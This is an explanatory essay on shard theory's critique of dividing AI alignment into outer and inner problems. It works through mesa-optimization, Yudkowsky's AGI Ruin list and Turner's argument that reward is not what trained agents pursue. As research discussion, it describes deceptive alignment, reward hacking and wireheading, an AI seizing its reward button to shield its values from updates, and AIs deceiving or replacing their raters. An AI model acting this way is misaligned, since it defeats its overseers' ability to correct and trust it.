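# Shard theory's case against dividing AI alignment into outer and inner problems

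## How alignment came to be divided into two problems (2019 to mid-2022)

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers intend. Since 2019 many of them have divided this task into two problems. Outer alignment is finding a training objective that expresses what the designers want, and inner alignment is getting the trained system to pursue that objective. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued against this division. They held that people do not acquire their values in this two-part way and that an AI need not either, and they called their own account shard theory. Turner finished a doctorate at Oregon State University that year, with work on why capable agents would tend to seek power, and Pope was a doctoral student there. Turner and Pope's critics included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute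 (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, and Soares was its executive director at the time.

### Training a maze robot

Suppose a robot has to find its way through a maze to a diamond at the far end. A neural network chooses each move based on an image from the robot's camera. The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is also the robot's policy, meaning the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does. The weights are random at the start, so the robot wanders aimlessly.

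Engineers do not set the weights by hand. In supervised learning they give the network examples together with the right answers, and a loss function turns the distance between its answer and the right one into a number. Calculus then yields the gradient, which gives for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient update moves all the weights a small step the other way:

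new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Pretraining is a long first round of such updates on a large body of data, usually with prediction as the task. The robot's network might be trained to predict the next frame in a million hours of video, and so learn what walls and diamonds look like before the robot enters a maze. Language models are pretrained the same way on text.

Reinforcement learning works without right answers. The robot tries something and a reward function assigns a number to the attempt, say 1 if it reaches the diamond and 0 if it does not. In the simplest method the update is:

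new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the moves made

When the robot reaches the diamond, the reward makes the moves it made in that run more likely in similar situations, and a run without reward changes nothing. A textbook by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, describes reinforcement learning as a search for the policy that maximizes cumulative reward. This describes the algorithm's search, but it doesn't settle whether the trained robot seeks reward, diamonds, or something else.

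### The definitions of 2019

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for that further question. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though its designer was. Gradient descent, which repeatedly updates the weights, does search, and they call it the base optimizer. Its criterion, which is expected reward in the robot's case, is the base objective.

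The network that gradient descent finds may be an optimizer too. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger said the paper is about what happens when training yields a model that is itself searching for ways to accomplish some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and calls the criterion it uses to choose its mesa-objective. For example, a maze robot has a mesa-objective if it holds a map, tries out routes on it and takes the route that scores best, but not if it only has habits, such as turning left at a grey wall. Nobody wrote down the criterion for scoring routes, which is whatever happened to produce good runs in training.

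Why would training produce such a network at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let there be N mazes, each of which needs a route of its own, and let the base optimizer have P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in play. It can spend f(x) bits on giving the robot the ability to do x bits of search by itself, and has to spread the rest over the N mazes. Each maze then receives

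(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. If every further bit of built-in search costs more than the last, the sum peaks where f′(x) = N, so the more varied the mazes, the more search it pays to build in. The paper concedes that the model rests on questionable simplifications. It adds an argument from length: a list of every turn in one long maze takes more room than a general recipe for solving mazes, so a training process with a bias towards short programs might find the recipe even if it only ever met a single maze.

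In these terms, the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the programmers' goal, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The inner problem arises only if a system contains a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues left open that engineers might avoid it by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising. They also granted that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it would be hard to check a given network for one without a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

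Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner failure with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in training mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may skilfully navigate to the red objects. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that it agrees with the base objective on past training data but not in every situation it might meet. The same ambiguity arises for the diamond robot if the diamond lies in the top right corner of every training maze, because seeking the corner and seeking the diamond then earn identical rewards. The case that worried Hubinger and colleagues most was deceptive alignment, in which the network models the base objective and scores well on it only as a means to some other end.

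They illustrated the gap with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced human brains that pursue other things, even leading some people to decide not to have children. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They meant it as a vivid picture and, to some extent, as proof that such a gap can occur.

Each of the two problems can be present or absent, which gives four cases. Suppose the designers want real diamonds. The reward comes either from a sensor that registers only real diamonds or from a camera system that also registers glass copies. After training, the robot enters a new maze with a real diamond in the middle, a glass copy near the entrance and nothing in the top right corner.

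| | Inner success: the robot pursues what the reward measures | Inner failure: the robot pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Outer success** (sensor) | It passes the glass and goes to the diamond. | It finds an efficient route to the empty corner. |
| **Outer failure** (camera) | It takes the glass, which is nearer. A photograph held up to the camera would do as well. | It goes to the empty corner, or it passes the glass and goes to the diamond. |

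The last possibility in the table follows from the definitions, though it may look like a mistake. The training mazes contained only real diamonds, so the camera's reward might well produce a robot that pursues real diamonds and ignores glass. The robot's objective would then differ from the reward, and the reward would differ from what the designers want. By the 2019 definitions, neither the outer nor the inner problem would be solved, even though the designers would have the robot they hoped for. Turner and Pope later emphasized cases like this one.

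### Five later versions

The lucky robot is a useful test for later definitions. Turner (2022) quotes several of them in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. In one, Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if all models optimal under it, in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data, are aligned. The 2019 wording compares a reward with an intention but doesn't specify the situations in which to compare them. Hubinger's definition covers every situation and every policy with a perfect score. The camera-based reward fails this definition because some of those policies fetch glass, even though the robot actually trained on it fetches diamonds. Even the sensor-based reward fails if one of its perfect-scoring policies jams the sensor or knocks down a bystander on the way.

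In 2021 Hubinger restated both terms using what he called training stories, which are accounts of how someone expects training to go. A training story has a training goal, which is a mechanistic description of the desired model, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce that model and not another. Outer alignment means finding a loss or reward function such that "a model that optimizes for that loss/reward function" would be a desirable training goal. Inner alignment means constructing a training rationale that results in a model that does optimize for that function.

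In this version, outer alignment fails for the camera because nobody should want a robot that aims at the camera's verdict. Inner alignment fails too, because the lucky robot does not aim at that verdict. The wider framework can still accommodate the lucky robot. An engineer could name "a robot that pursues real diamonds" as the training goal and give as part of the rationale that the robot will meet only real diamonds while it learns. This plan would not require the robot to optimize for its reward.

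In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger wrote that phrasing the two problems as training stories makes clear "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology". The terms assume that designers first look for an aligned loss function and then try to obtain a model that optimizes for it, which is one kind of training story among many.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, took a similarly narrow view of the terms. He told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, that one cannot in general divide a system into outer and inner parts, and that he mostly used the words for a particular two-step plan. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want, ideally exactly, though it may be enough to do so "well enough to be getting on with". The second is to build a system that has internalized that objective, or is "not doing any other optimization beyond pursuit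 of that objective".

Step two requires the robot to pursue only diamonds, so a robot that also valued a full battery for its own sake would fail even with a perfect sensor. Step one is less strict than Hubinger's limit. In comments on a draft of Turner's essay, Christiano explained that the reward need only correlate with what humans value over the states the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two will differ. The camera would meet this standard in a building with no glass. Filan pointed out an ambiguity, which Christiano acknowledged. Step one produces a score for whole behaviours ("how good is it to deploy this robot?"), while step two needs a goal that the robot can hold ("get the diamond"). The plan relies on the hope that the system will adopt the score, or some reflection of it, as its goal.

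The researcher Daniel Ziegler told Turner that his own working version consisted of two guarantees. The first, which is roughly outer alignment, is that people can evaluate and grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand. The second, roughly inner alignment, is that the AI's decision is at least adequate, or not catastrophic, in every possible deployment situation. Neither guarantee is about what the AI pursues. A corner-seeking robot that reaches the empty corner and stands there harmlessly would meet the second guarantee, if harmlessness is enough, even though it clearly fails at inner alignment by the 2019 standard. A robot that runs over a toddler while pursuing exactly what the sensor measures would violate the second guarantee.

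The most permissive definition is one Hubinger gave Turner in private, under which the aim is a model with the same goal that the loss or reward function *describes*. If the reward is for gold coins, the training goal is an agent that cares about gold coins for their own sake. Turner worked through an example in a dialogue that Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his view. A person watches a robot through a window and presses a reward button when it touches a coin. A clever enough robot could replace the window with a convincing display, but that flaw need not matter, because nobody is trying to get a robot that optimizes for button presses. Hubinger did expect that in practice designers would need more reward data, to rule out a liking for silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception.

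On this reading, the camera's reward "describes" diamonds, the lucky robot pursues diamonds, and both problems count as solved. Under the 2019 definitions, the same camera and robot fail on both counts. An objection to "outer and inner alignment" can therefore be strong against one version of the distinction but irrelevant to another, and Turner acknowledged that his criticism did not apply equally to all versions.

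### Yudkowsky's list of June 2022

The terms also shaped the best-known case for pessimism, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Posted to the forum LessWrong on June 5, it gives a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that people are not on course to achieve alignment in time and on the first attempt that counts, though he does not call it impossible in principle. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

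Items 16 to 24, in the copy that MIRI hosts, appear under the heading "Central difficulties of outer and inner alignment". In item 16, which concerns inner alignment, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact loss function does not create a representation of that function inside the AI that the AI keeps pursuing when its surroundings change. His evidence is evolution, the only case he knows of, and how strong that evidence is later became a separate dispute. He also argues on theoretical grounds that the first solutions a real, limited search finds are not the inner-aligned ones. On this view, no amount of training with a perfect diamond sensor would produce a robot devoted to diamonds.

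The more general problem, according to item 17, is that researchers have no systematic way to put a particular inner property into a system or to verify that it is there, because a loss function operates on observable behaviour. A robot that walks to the diamond every time may be doing so to mislead its makers.

In item 18, on the outer problem, Yudkowsky argues that no signal reliably shows whether an output is aligned, since an AI can also earn a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give it. Even if inner alignment succeeded and the AI cared about exactly this reward signal, he writes, it "will kill you" if it optimizes strongly for the signal. Item 20 adds that even honest human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a system that learns their ratings faithfully learns those errors too.

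In item 19, Yudkowsky says there is no known way to use loss functions, sense data and rewards to point something inside an AI at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of the sense data and the reward. In the maze, this is the difference between pointing the AI at the diamond and pointing it at the image of a diamond. He allows that human motives point partly at the outside world and that a machine's might come to do so by accident, but he says nobody knows how to make this happen on purpose.

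Item 21 contrasts beliefs with goals. When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back" because its predictions fail, and a gradient update corrects the machinery that produced them. Nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the loss function on the training cases but departs from it elsewhere, and many different goals are stable once a system holds them. Yudkowsky concludes that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." In item 22, he attributes this asymmetry to general intelligence having a relatively simple core that training can find and that works almost anywhere, while alignment has no comparable core. On this account, a robot that left its mazes for the wider world would keep its skill at finding routes, but nothing similar would keep it interested in diamonds.

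## July 2022: the argument that reward is not what a trained agent pursues

In item 18 of his list, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cares about exactly its reward signal and kills people by optimizing for it. On July 25, 2022, seven weeks after the list appeared, Turner posted the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* on the same forum. He argued that reinforcement learning probably does not tend to produce such an AI. By his own account, he had still believed the opposite when he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

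Turner was arguing against the idea that training produces reward optimizers. By his definition, a reward optimizer gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. For example, suppose the diamond robot has to choose between two corridors. One leads to a technician who will type in a reward of 1, but there is no diamond. The other leads to a diamond, but the reward circuit is off. If the robot knows this and consistently goes to the technician, it is a reward optimizer. A reward optimizer need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it, so this definition is looser than the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer.

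### Three claims under one title

Whether a trained agent pursues reward is a question of fact about the particular network, not a matter of definition. Turner opens with a textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Like CeSIA's definition, this leaves open what the trained policy pursues. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the forum and admitted that the word "reward" had misled him, thought Turner was right to insist on this point.

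Turner also claims that a reward function does not express a goal. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while a reward only determines how training changes the network. He compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without resembling it. He originally wrote that reward is "not an optimization target at all", but later softened this to the claim that reward does not automatically describe the trained AI's values.

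Turner's boldest claim is his prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward intrinsically and primarily. He expected them to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward, as he thinks people do. Several of his critics accepted that reward is not by definition the agent's goal but still expected training to produce reward optimizers.

### The update, worked through

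The mathematics behind the chisel is short. Suppose a robot has two moves, left and right, and only two weights, *a* and *b*. Such weights are called logits, and they fix the probabilities:

P(left) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both weights start at 0, so each move has probability 0.5. REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992, then applies the rule from the maze example, changing the weights by step size × reward × gradient of log P(move made).

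When the robot goes left, the gradient is 1 − P(left) for *a* and −P(right) for *b*. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, *a* rises by 0.5 and *b* falls by 0.5. The probability of going left rises to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A second rewarded left turn moves each weight by only 0.27 and raises the probability to about 0.82. If going right earns no reward, a right turn leaves both weights unchanged.

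The rule comes from the expected reward, which is the sum of P(move) × reward(move) over the moves. Because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the gradient of expected reward is

Σ P(move) × reward(move) × gradient of log P(move)

which is the average of the updates that the robot would receive over many tries. At the start, *a* rises by 0.5 in half the cases and by nothing in the other half. The average of 0.25 is exactly the slope of expected reward in *a*. On average, then, the algorithm does climb towards more reward, and the textbooks are right about that.

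But the robot chooses before the reward arrives, and the reward only scales the resulting change to its policy. In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik had already concluded from this that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since the policy has no direct access to it and at best holds an accurate representation of it.

A small variation shows why reward is a poor measure of how good an outcome is. Suppose the reward is 11 for going left and 10 for going right, which ranks the outcomes the same way as 1 and 0. If the robot happens to try right first, its weights move by −5 and +5, and the probability of going right jumps to 0.99995. The robot is now very likely to keep choosing the worse move. The extra 10 doesn't change the average update over both possible first moves, and practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce such accidents.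 Still, the result of a single run depends on the size of the rewards and the order in which the robot receives them, as well as on their ranking.

Engineers sometimes use reward in this way on purpose. In reward shaping, they reward a robot for intermediate steps, such as facing the diamond, that nobody values for their own sake. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the usual practice of treating rewards as preferences.

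### A button worth 100

The robot now has a third move, pressing a button, which gives a reward of 100. It initially presses the button with probability 0.01 and moves left or right with probability 0.495 each. Moving left still gives a reward of 1, and moving right gives none.

Suppose the robot goes left. The button's logit falls by 0.01, and its probability drops from 1 percent to about 0.87 percent. The button's reward of 100 does not enter this calculation. If the engineers raised it to a million, every weight would be the same as with a reward of 100 for as long as the robot never pressed the button. The formula supports Turner's claim that a reward does not influence an agent merely by existing.

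If the robot presses the button once by chance, the logit for pressing rises by 99 and the logit for each other move falls by 49.5. The probability of any other move is then about 3 × 10⁻⁶³, so one accidental press makes the robot a button-presser for good. Such an accident is likely in a long training run. If the probability of a press stayed at 1 percent per try, the robot would have a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 tries without one, and practically no chance of getting through 1,000.

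The expected update favors pressing the button even before the robot has pressed it. Averaged over all three moves, the update raises the button's logit by 0.985 and lowers the logit for left by 0.245, although 99 runs in 100 contain no press. The average gradient can therefore support the opposite conclusion from the gradients the robot actually receives.

This robot would not be a reward optimizer, because it has only three weights and no concept of reward. If an engineer disconnected the button and put a working one beside it, the robot would keep pressing the dead one. So the example shows that a large reward can instill a lasting habit, but not that it can create a desire for reward. Even so, the robot would no longer fetch diamonds as the engineers wanted.

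Turner considers the possibility that an AI presses the reward button early in training, and he advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model what pressing would do to it. He writes that people keep cocaine out of the crib for mechanistically similar reasons. His prediction therefore depends partly on how engineers arrange the training.

### Pizza and trash

Turner uses an example to make the argument for larger networks. A person goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the part of learning that decides which earlier computations to strengthen or weaken, then strengthens the ones that led to the reward. These might include the expectation of a good time with friends, the thought that there is a pizzeria close by, and the routine for taking out a wallet. They become more likely in similar situations, and none of them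 is about reward. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would have been strengthened too. Turner sees this as the most direct path to a reward optimizer, and it requires an agent that already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

In a footnote to the same essay, Turner guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his argument because it looks a lot like the choice by which he defines a reward optimizer. He can reply that pleasure and the brain's learning signal may be different, and he says he doesn't know how they are related. But the human case is then less clear evidence for either side.

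Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. He replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen routines for those. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, which would make it press the button more in future. Turner asks why a robot that had been reinforced for putting away trash would want that. Pope adds that the robot might seize the button to protect its values from updates it disliked.

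The first version of the essay explained this example by saying that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. On November 15, 2022, Turner added a note that this does not always hold for policy-gradient methods, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The two-weight robot is a counterexample to the first version, because it went left by chance and the update created a preference for left rather than strengthening an existing one.

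The correction slightly weakens the trash argument, because if updates can create new computations, a robot that has never thought about reward could still learn to. Turner answers that training adjusts a network most easily along concepts it already has. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. This claim about how networks learn is plausible, but the update formula doesn't establish it.

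One objection is that a robot might think early on that putting trash away leads to reward, and that training would then reinforce that thought. Turner replies by asking why a robot in a blue room wouldn't think that putting trash away leads to blue walls. The comparison works for a robot with one task in one room, but in varied training the wall colour changes while reward follows every success. Turner grants part of this: if an agent has to solve mazes and write sonnets, reward-based thinking may gain strength from all of its tasks, and each task-specific skill only from its own.

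AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that a sufficiently intelligent policy would have the concept of reward anyway, because it would know a lot about machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed, and where the essay had said that reward does not "magically" spawn thoughts about reward and reinforce them, he changed the word to "automatically". Ngo still argued that if reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, it is at least plausible as a terminal one, unless very different processes create the two kinds. In 2025 Turner also conceded that pretraining on text could give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

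### What the convergence theorems assume

Some mathematical results do guarantee that an algorithm ends with a policy of maximal reward. Turner uses value iteration as his example. This algorithm keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly replaces each entry:

value of a state = highest, over the available moves, of (reward + discount × value of the next state)

Suppose a drug gives a reward of 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. The states one, two and three moves from the drug have values of 100, 90 and 81, and a state twenty moves away still has a value of about 13.5. If a diamond with a reward of 1 lies one move from that state in the other direction, an agent following the finished table still heads for the drug. Turner comments that if such guarantees held for people, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other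 side of the world.

The guarantee depends on complete information. Value iteration starts with a full list of states, actions and rewards, and versions that learn by experience have to keep trying every action in every state. A real agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gave the example that it would have to try dropping an anvil on its own head. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to capable agents in the real world, "even in spirit".

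Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning who became the essay's most persistent critic, used the board game Othello to illustrate what training to convergence would produce. If the game had a button that won on the first move, he argued, a fully optimized agent would press it and need to know nothing else about Othello. Turner questioned whether this describes practical systems, since developers stop training large models long before convergence. Branwen agreed that most agents outside simple problems would not fully converge, though he thought smaller specialized ones might come close.

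Christiano pointed out a gap in the argument from exploration: it doesn't explain why an agent that has never visited the button should learn to pursue the task instead of reward. He argued that the agent would do so only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that the two might be hard to tell apart in the first few examples. An agent could learn to pursue the task, the reward or both, and he thought it difficult to predict which.

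Another reader pointed out that some people do travel abroad for drugs, and some become addicts. People can plan a trip to a distant reward they have only heard about, so a lack of exploration protects only agents that learn solely from their own rewards.

### Selected for reward, and for whatever goes with it

Turner argues that training need not select for agents that want a high score just because engineers keep the policies that score well. By the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced people who pursue genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things. Mikulik had already pointed out that sperm and egg donation would be far more popular if people optimised for replication, rather than just being optimised for it.

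His more concrete reply does not depend on evolution. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, much like the red doors in the 2019 paper, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Training does not favor any of these three motives, because they all earn the same score. Anyone who expects the agent to want reward in particular needs another reason, such as that reward is the simplest of the three for the network to represent.

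Christiano gave a different reason. He wrote that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher with "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" than with "try to complete the task". Gradient descent should therefore favour the first over time. The camera from the maze example shows how this could happen. Suppose the camera gives reward for the real diamond in 990 of 1,000 training runs, and in the other 10 a smudge on the lens makes it give reward for a piece of glass. A robot that pursues diamonds gets 990 rewards, while one that correctly predicts the camera and pursues its reward gets 1,000. Turner's tie between motives holds only where the reward contains no errors that the agent could exploit.

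The effect of those ten runs depends on when the agent's aims settle. Turner expected an agent to settle on some historical correlate of reward before it could think about reward at all, and then to avoid the button because pressing it would not get any trash put away. Such an agent may leave those ten rewards uncollected. But if its aims can still change as its understanding grows, the pressure Christiano described has time to shape them. Neither man had an experiment on an agent that understood its own training.

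Christiano also doubted the use of humans as evidence. He wrote that human brains do much more than search for rewarding policies, and he did not think that the fear of death, or the wish for one's children to succeed, fit a theory in which all desires come from an internal reward. If he is right, the fact that few people optimize for reward is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would produce on its own.

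### Agents that plan

REINFORCE is model-free, meaning that it adjusts the policy after each reward without predicting what an action will lead to. A model-based agent predicts outcomes and chooses among them. If it chooses by predicted reward, then saying that it pursues reward seems to simply describe how it works.

The purest case of a reward-maximizing agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Turner grants that, unless its reward were something like a constant, AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, meaning it would take control of its own reward channel. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training process approaches AIXI in the limit.

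Tree search is harder to dismiss, since working systems use it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, explores possible continuations of a game before each move. It scores finished games as won or lost, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions it does not play out. In the comments on Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Beren Millidge described such agents as hybrids whose search directly maximizes reward, guided by heuristics that the network has distilled from earlier searches. He expected AI to develop in this direction and saw most of the danger there.

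Turner accepted that a search which scores its end states by actual reward optimizes reward, but denied that AlphaZero as a whole does. Most of its evaluations come from the learned network, which might track some correlate of reward. Byrnes made a related point about future systems. An AGI considering whether to invent a new kind of microscope cannot use an external reward function to score such a vague idea. It has to rely on a learned estimate of value, which may never match the reward because the world keeps changing and is too large to explore.

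Branwen saw the network as only a cache that saves the search some work. The further the search goes, the more it corrects the network's errors, until it reaches the true outcome of the game. As evidence, he cited that such programs give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory safer. They get reward only for winning, and they maximize their chance of winning rather than the margin.

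This is good evidence that the programs are not pursuing a crude stand-in such as captured pieces. But it doesn't show whether they pursue reward or victory, because in Go the two always coincide. Testing that would require a program that understands its reward channel and can choose between winning a game for no reward and losing one for a reward.

Branwen's other objection is that REINFORCE itself can produce a policy that tracks reward and adapts to it without further weight updates. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull left. If someone then freezes its weights and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left, as Turner would expect. A recurrent network, which has a memory, behaves differently if it is trained by the same method with its past rewards as input and the levers swapped from time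 to time. After training, with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then changes over.

Mikulik's observation that a policy has no direct access to reward thus holds for the usual arrangement, but designers can give a policy that access. The network trained on the levers is still not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because there is no separate task for it to neglect in favor of reward. Branwen noted that the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that stays with a lever or switches depending on recent rewards. But he had shown that model-free training does not guarantee a policy that ignores reward.

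In an exchange with Branwen about tree search, Turner admitted that he should have stated the essay's scope at the start. A note dated September 18, 2023 now limits *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner later insisted that only his analysis was limited to these methods, and that the lesson applied more widely. Byrnes, who agreed with much of the essay, had suggested narrowing it differently, by changing "won't" to "won't necessarily" in the claim about agents maximizing reward.

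### The algorithm's target and the policy's

Ngo thought the title caused confusion by implying that there was only one target. He preferred to separate the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy, and to avoid asking what "the agent" optimizes, since "agent" can mean either the algorithm or the policy. He predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if this distinction were made. He compared Turner's complaint about the textbooks to telling biologists that evolution does not optimize for genetic fitness because people don't.

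A later essay, *Two notions of a goal* (2025), similarly distinguishes "target states", which a learned policy leads an agent to pursue, from the "success metric", the output of the reward function. The diamond is a target state, and the number 1 is a value of the success metric.

In a footnote, Turner credits Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* with the point that reward optimizes an agent without the agent necessarily optimizing for reward. He says he goes further in several ways, for example by arguing that reward does not encode a goal at all. He also predicts that trained agents probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal. Mikulik had also anticipated some of the practical advice. Besides outer and inner alignment, he described an "end-to-end" approach, in which training would give the agent a friendly objective directly, without first putting that objective into the reward.

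Mikulik co-wrote the 2019 paper with Chris van Merwijk and Hubinger, among others, and those two objected that it had already made the basic point. Van Merwijk added that deceptive alignment makes sense only if one thinks of training as reinforcing whatever computations led to a good score. Turner replied that the paper covered at most half of his essay, because it still called the reward function an "objective". Van Merwijk considered that a choice of words. The two sides seem to have disagreed very little on this point about how training works.

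They disagreed more about how many people were still making the mistake. Turner told his readers to distrust any reasoning that assumed agents optimize reward until someone supported it in another way. He also advised them to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and to ask how to grow good cognition inside the agent. Ngo thought this went much too far and that fewer people were confused than Turner supposed. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said that people generally understood the point when he explained it but had not applied it to the rest of their thinking.

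In a later retrospective on the essay, Turner described a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization as the default behavior of trained agents. A reader of the retrospective suspected that Bengio meant the training algorithm, but Turner was fairly sure that Bengio meant the trained policies.

Bengio had cited work by Michael Cohen, who argues that advanced agents will interfere with the process that gives them reward. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an unknown environment, and derives from them that such an agent would cause everyone to die. Even if the derivation is sound, it applies only to agents that meet the assumptions, and Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not by default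 produce an agent whose goal is reward.

In May 2023, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum reversed Turner's title, arguing that reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers, the people who try to make AI more powerful. Its author accepted the narrow point that a trained policy does not necessarily act to maximize reward. But people compare training methods by the scores of the resulting policies, as well as by cost and generality, and keep the best methods. This adds a second round of selection on top of gradient descent. The author predicted that Dreamer, a powerful and general method, would produce something closer to a reward maximizer than the simpler algorithms that safety researchers had been studying. Turner doubted that selection by people was strong enough to produce policies that pursue reward.

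## September 2022: how shard theory says values form

Turner had argued in July that trained agents do not usually pursue reward, which raised the question of what they pursue instead. He and Pope answered it for people first. *The shard theory of human values*, which they posted to LessWrong in early September 2022, describes a person's values as a collection of influences on decisions, called shards. Each shard grew out of past rewards and becomes active only in certain situations. On AXRP in June 2023, Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

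A few weeks before that essay, David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) presented the idea as a research programme on reinforcement learning in general. The programme aims to predict which values an agent will learn from a given schedule of rewards. Udell also starts from people, since they are the only generally intelligent agents of this kind that anyone can study.

### Three assumptions about the brain

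Pope and Turner first assume that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. The connections in a newborn's cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception and thought, are mostly random, like the weights of an untrained network. Newborns do have some reflexes, which Udell attributes to the brainstem.

Shard theory's second assumption is that the brain learns by prediction. It guesses what it is about to sense and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. Udell's example is guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision and then looking at it. Language models learn from text in much the same way during pretraining. Udell thinks that rewards come too rarely to train a capable brain on their own.

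The third assumption is that inborn circuits beneath the cortex provide the rewards. These circuits respond to simple signals such as sugar on the tongue and strengthen whatever the cortex was doing shortly before. To illustrate how crude this method might be, Udell gives a hypothetical rule that strengthens every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds but was not already running before that. Such a rule would also strengthen many irrelevant twitches, but a twitch that rarely leads to reward gains little in the long run.

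Turner had argued in July 2022 that inborn circuits have to work with simple signals. Genes can build a sugar detector on the tongue, but they cannot simply wire the concept of death to fear, because a child learns that concept and nothing fixes in advance where in the brain it will form. On this view, complicated values have to develop from simple rewards.

### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that comes to value juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random, and eventually it gets some juice in its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that preceded the reward, including those that responded to the sight of the juice and moved the arm. After a few such rewards, the baby has a simple reflex to grab and drink any juice it sees in front of it.

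The reflex can then extend to earlier steps. In Udell's version, the baby happens to scream and an adult brings a lollipop closer. The bright red disk sets off the grabbing reflex, and the reward strengthens both the grabbing and the screaming.

Meanwhile, predictive learning gives the baby a rough model of the room, including objects it can't currently see. Suppose this model places juice behind the baby. The baby happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it. The reward makes the baby more likely to turn around when its model places juice behind it.

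A belief about where the juice is can now trigger the behaviour, even with no juice in view. This matters for Yudkowsky's item 19, where he says nobody knows how to point an AI at things in the world rather than at its sense data. In Pope and Turner's story, ordinary learning does this for the baby, because credit assignment can work with the concepts in the baby's world model.

Planning develops from the same parts. The baby has learned to predict the effects of its own movements, so it can acquire a rule like "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it". Such rules lead to more rewards than random movements do, so credit assignment strengthens them. Eventually the baby can make crude plans, considering several steps before it moves.

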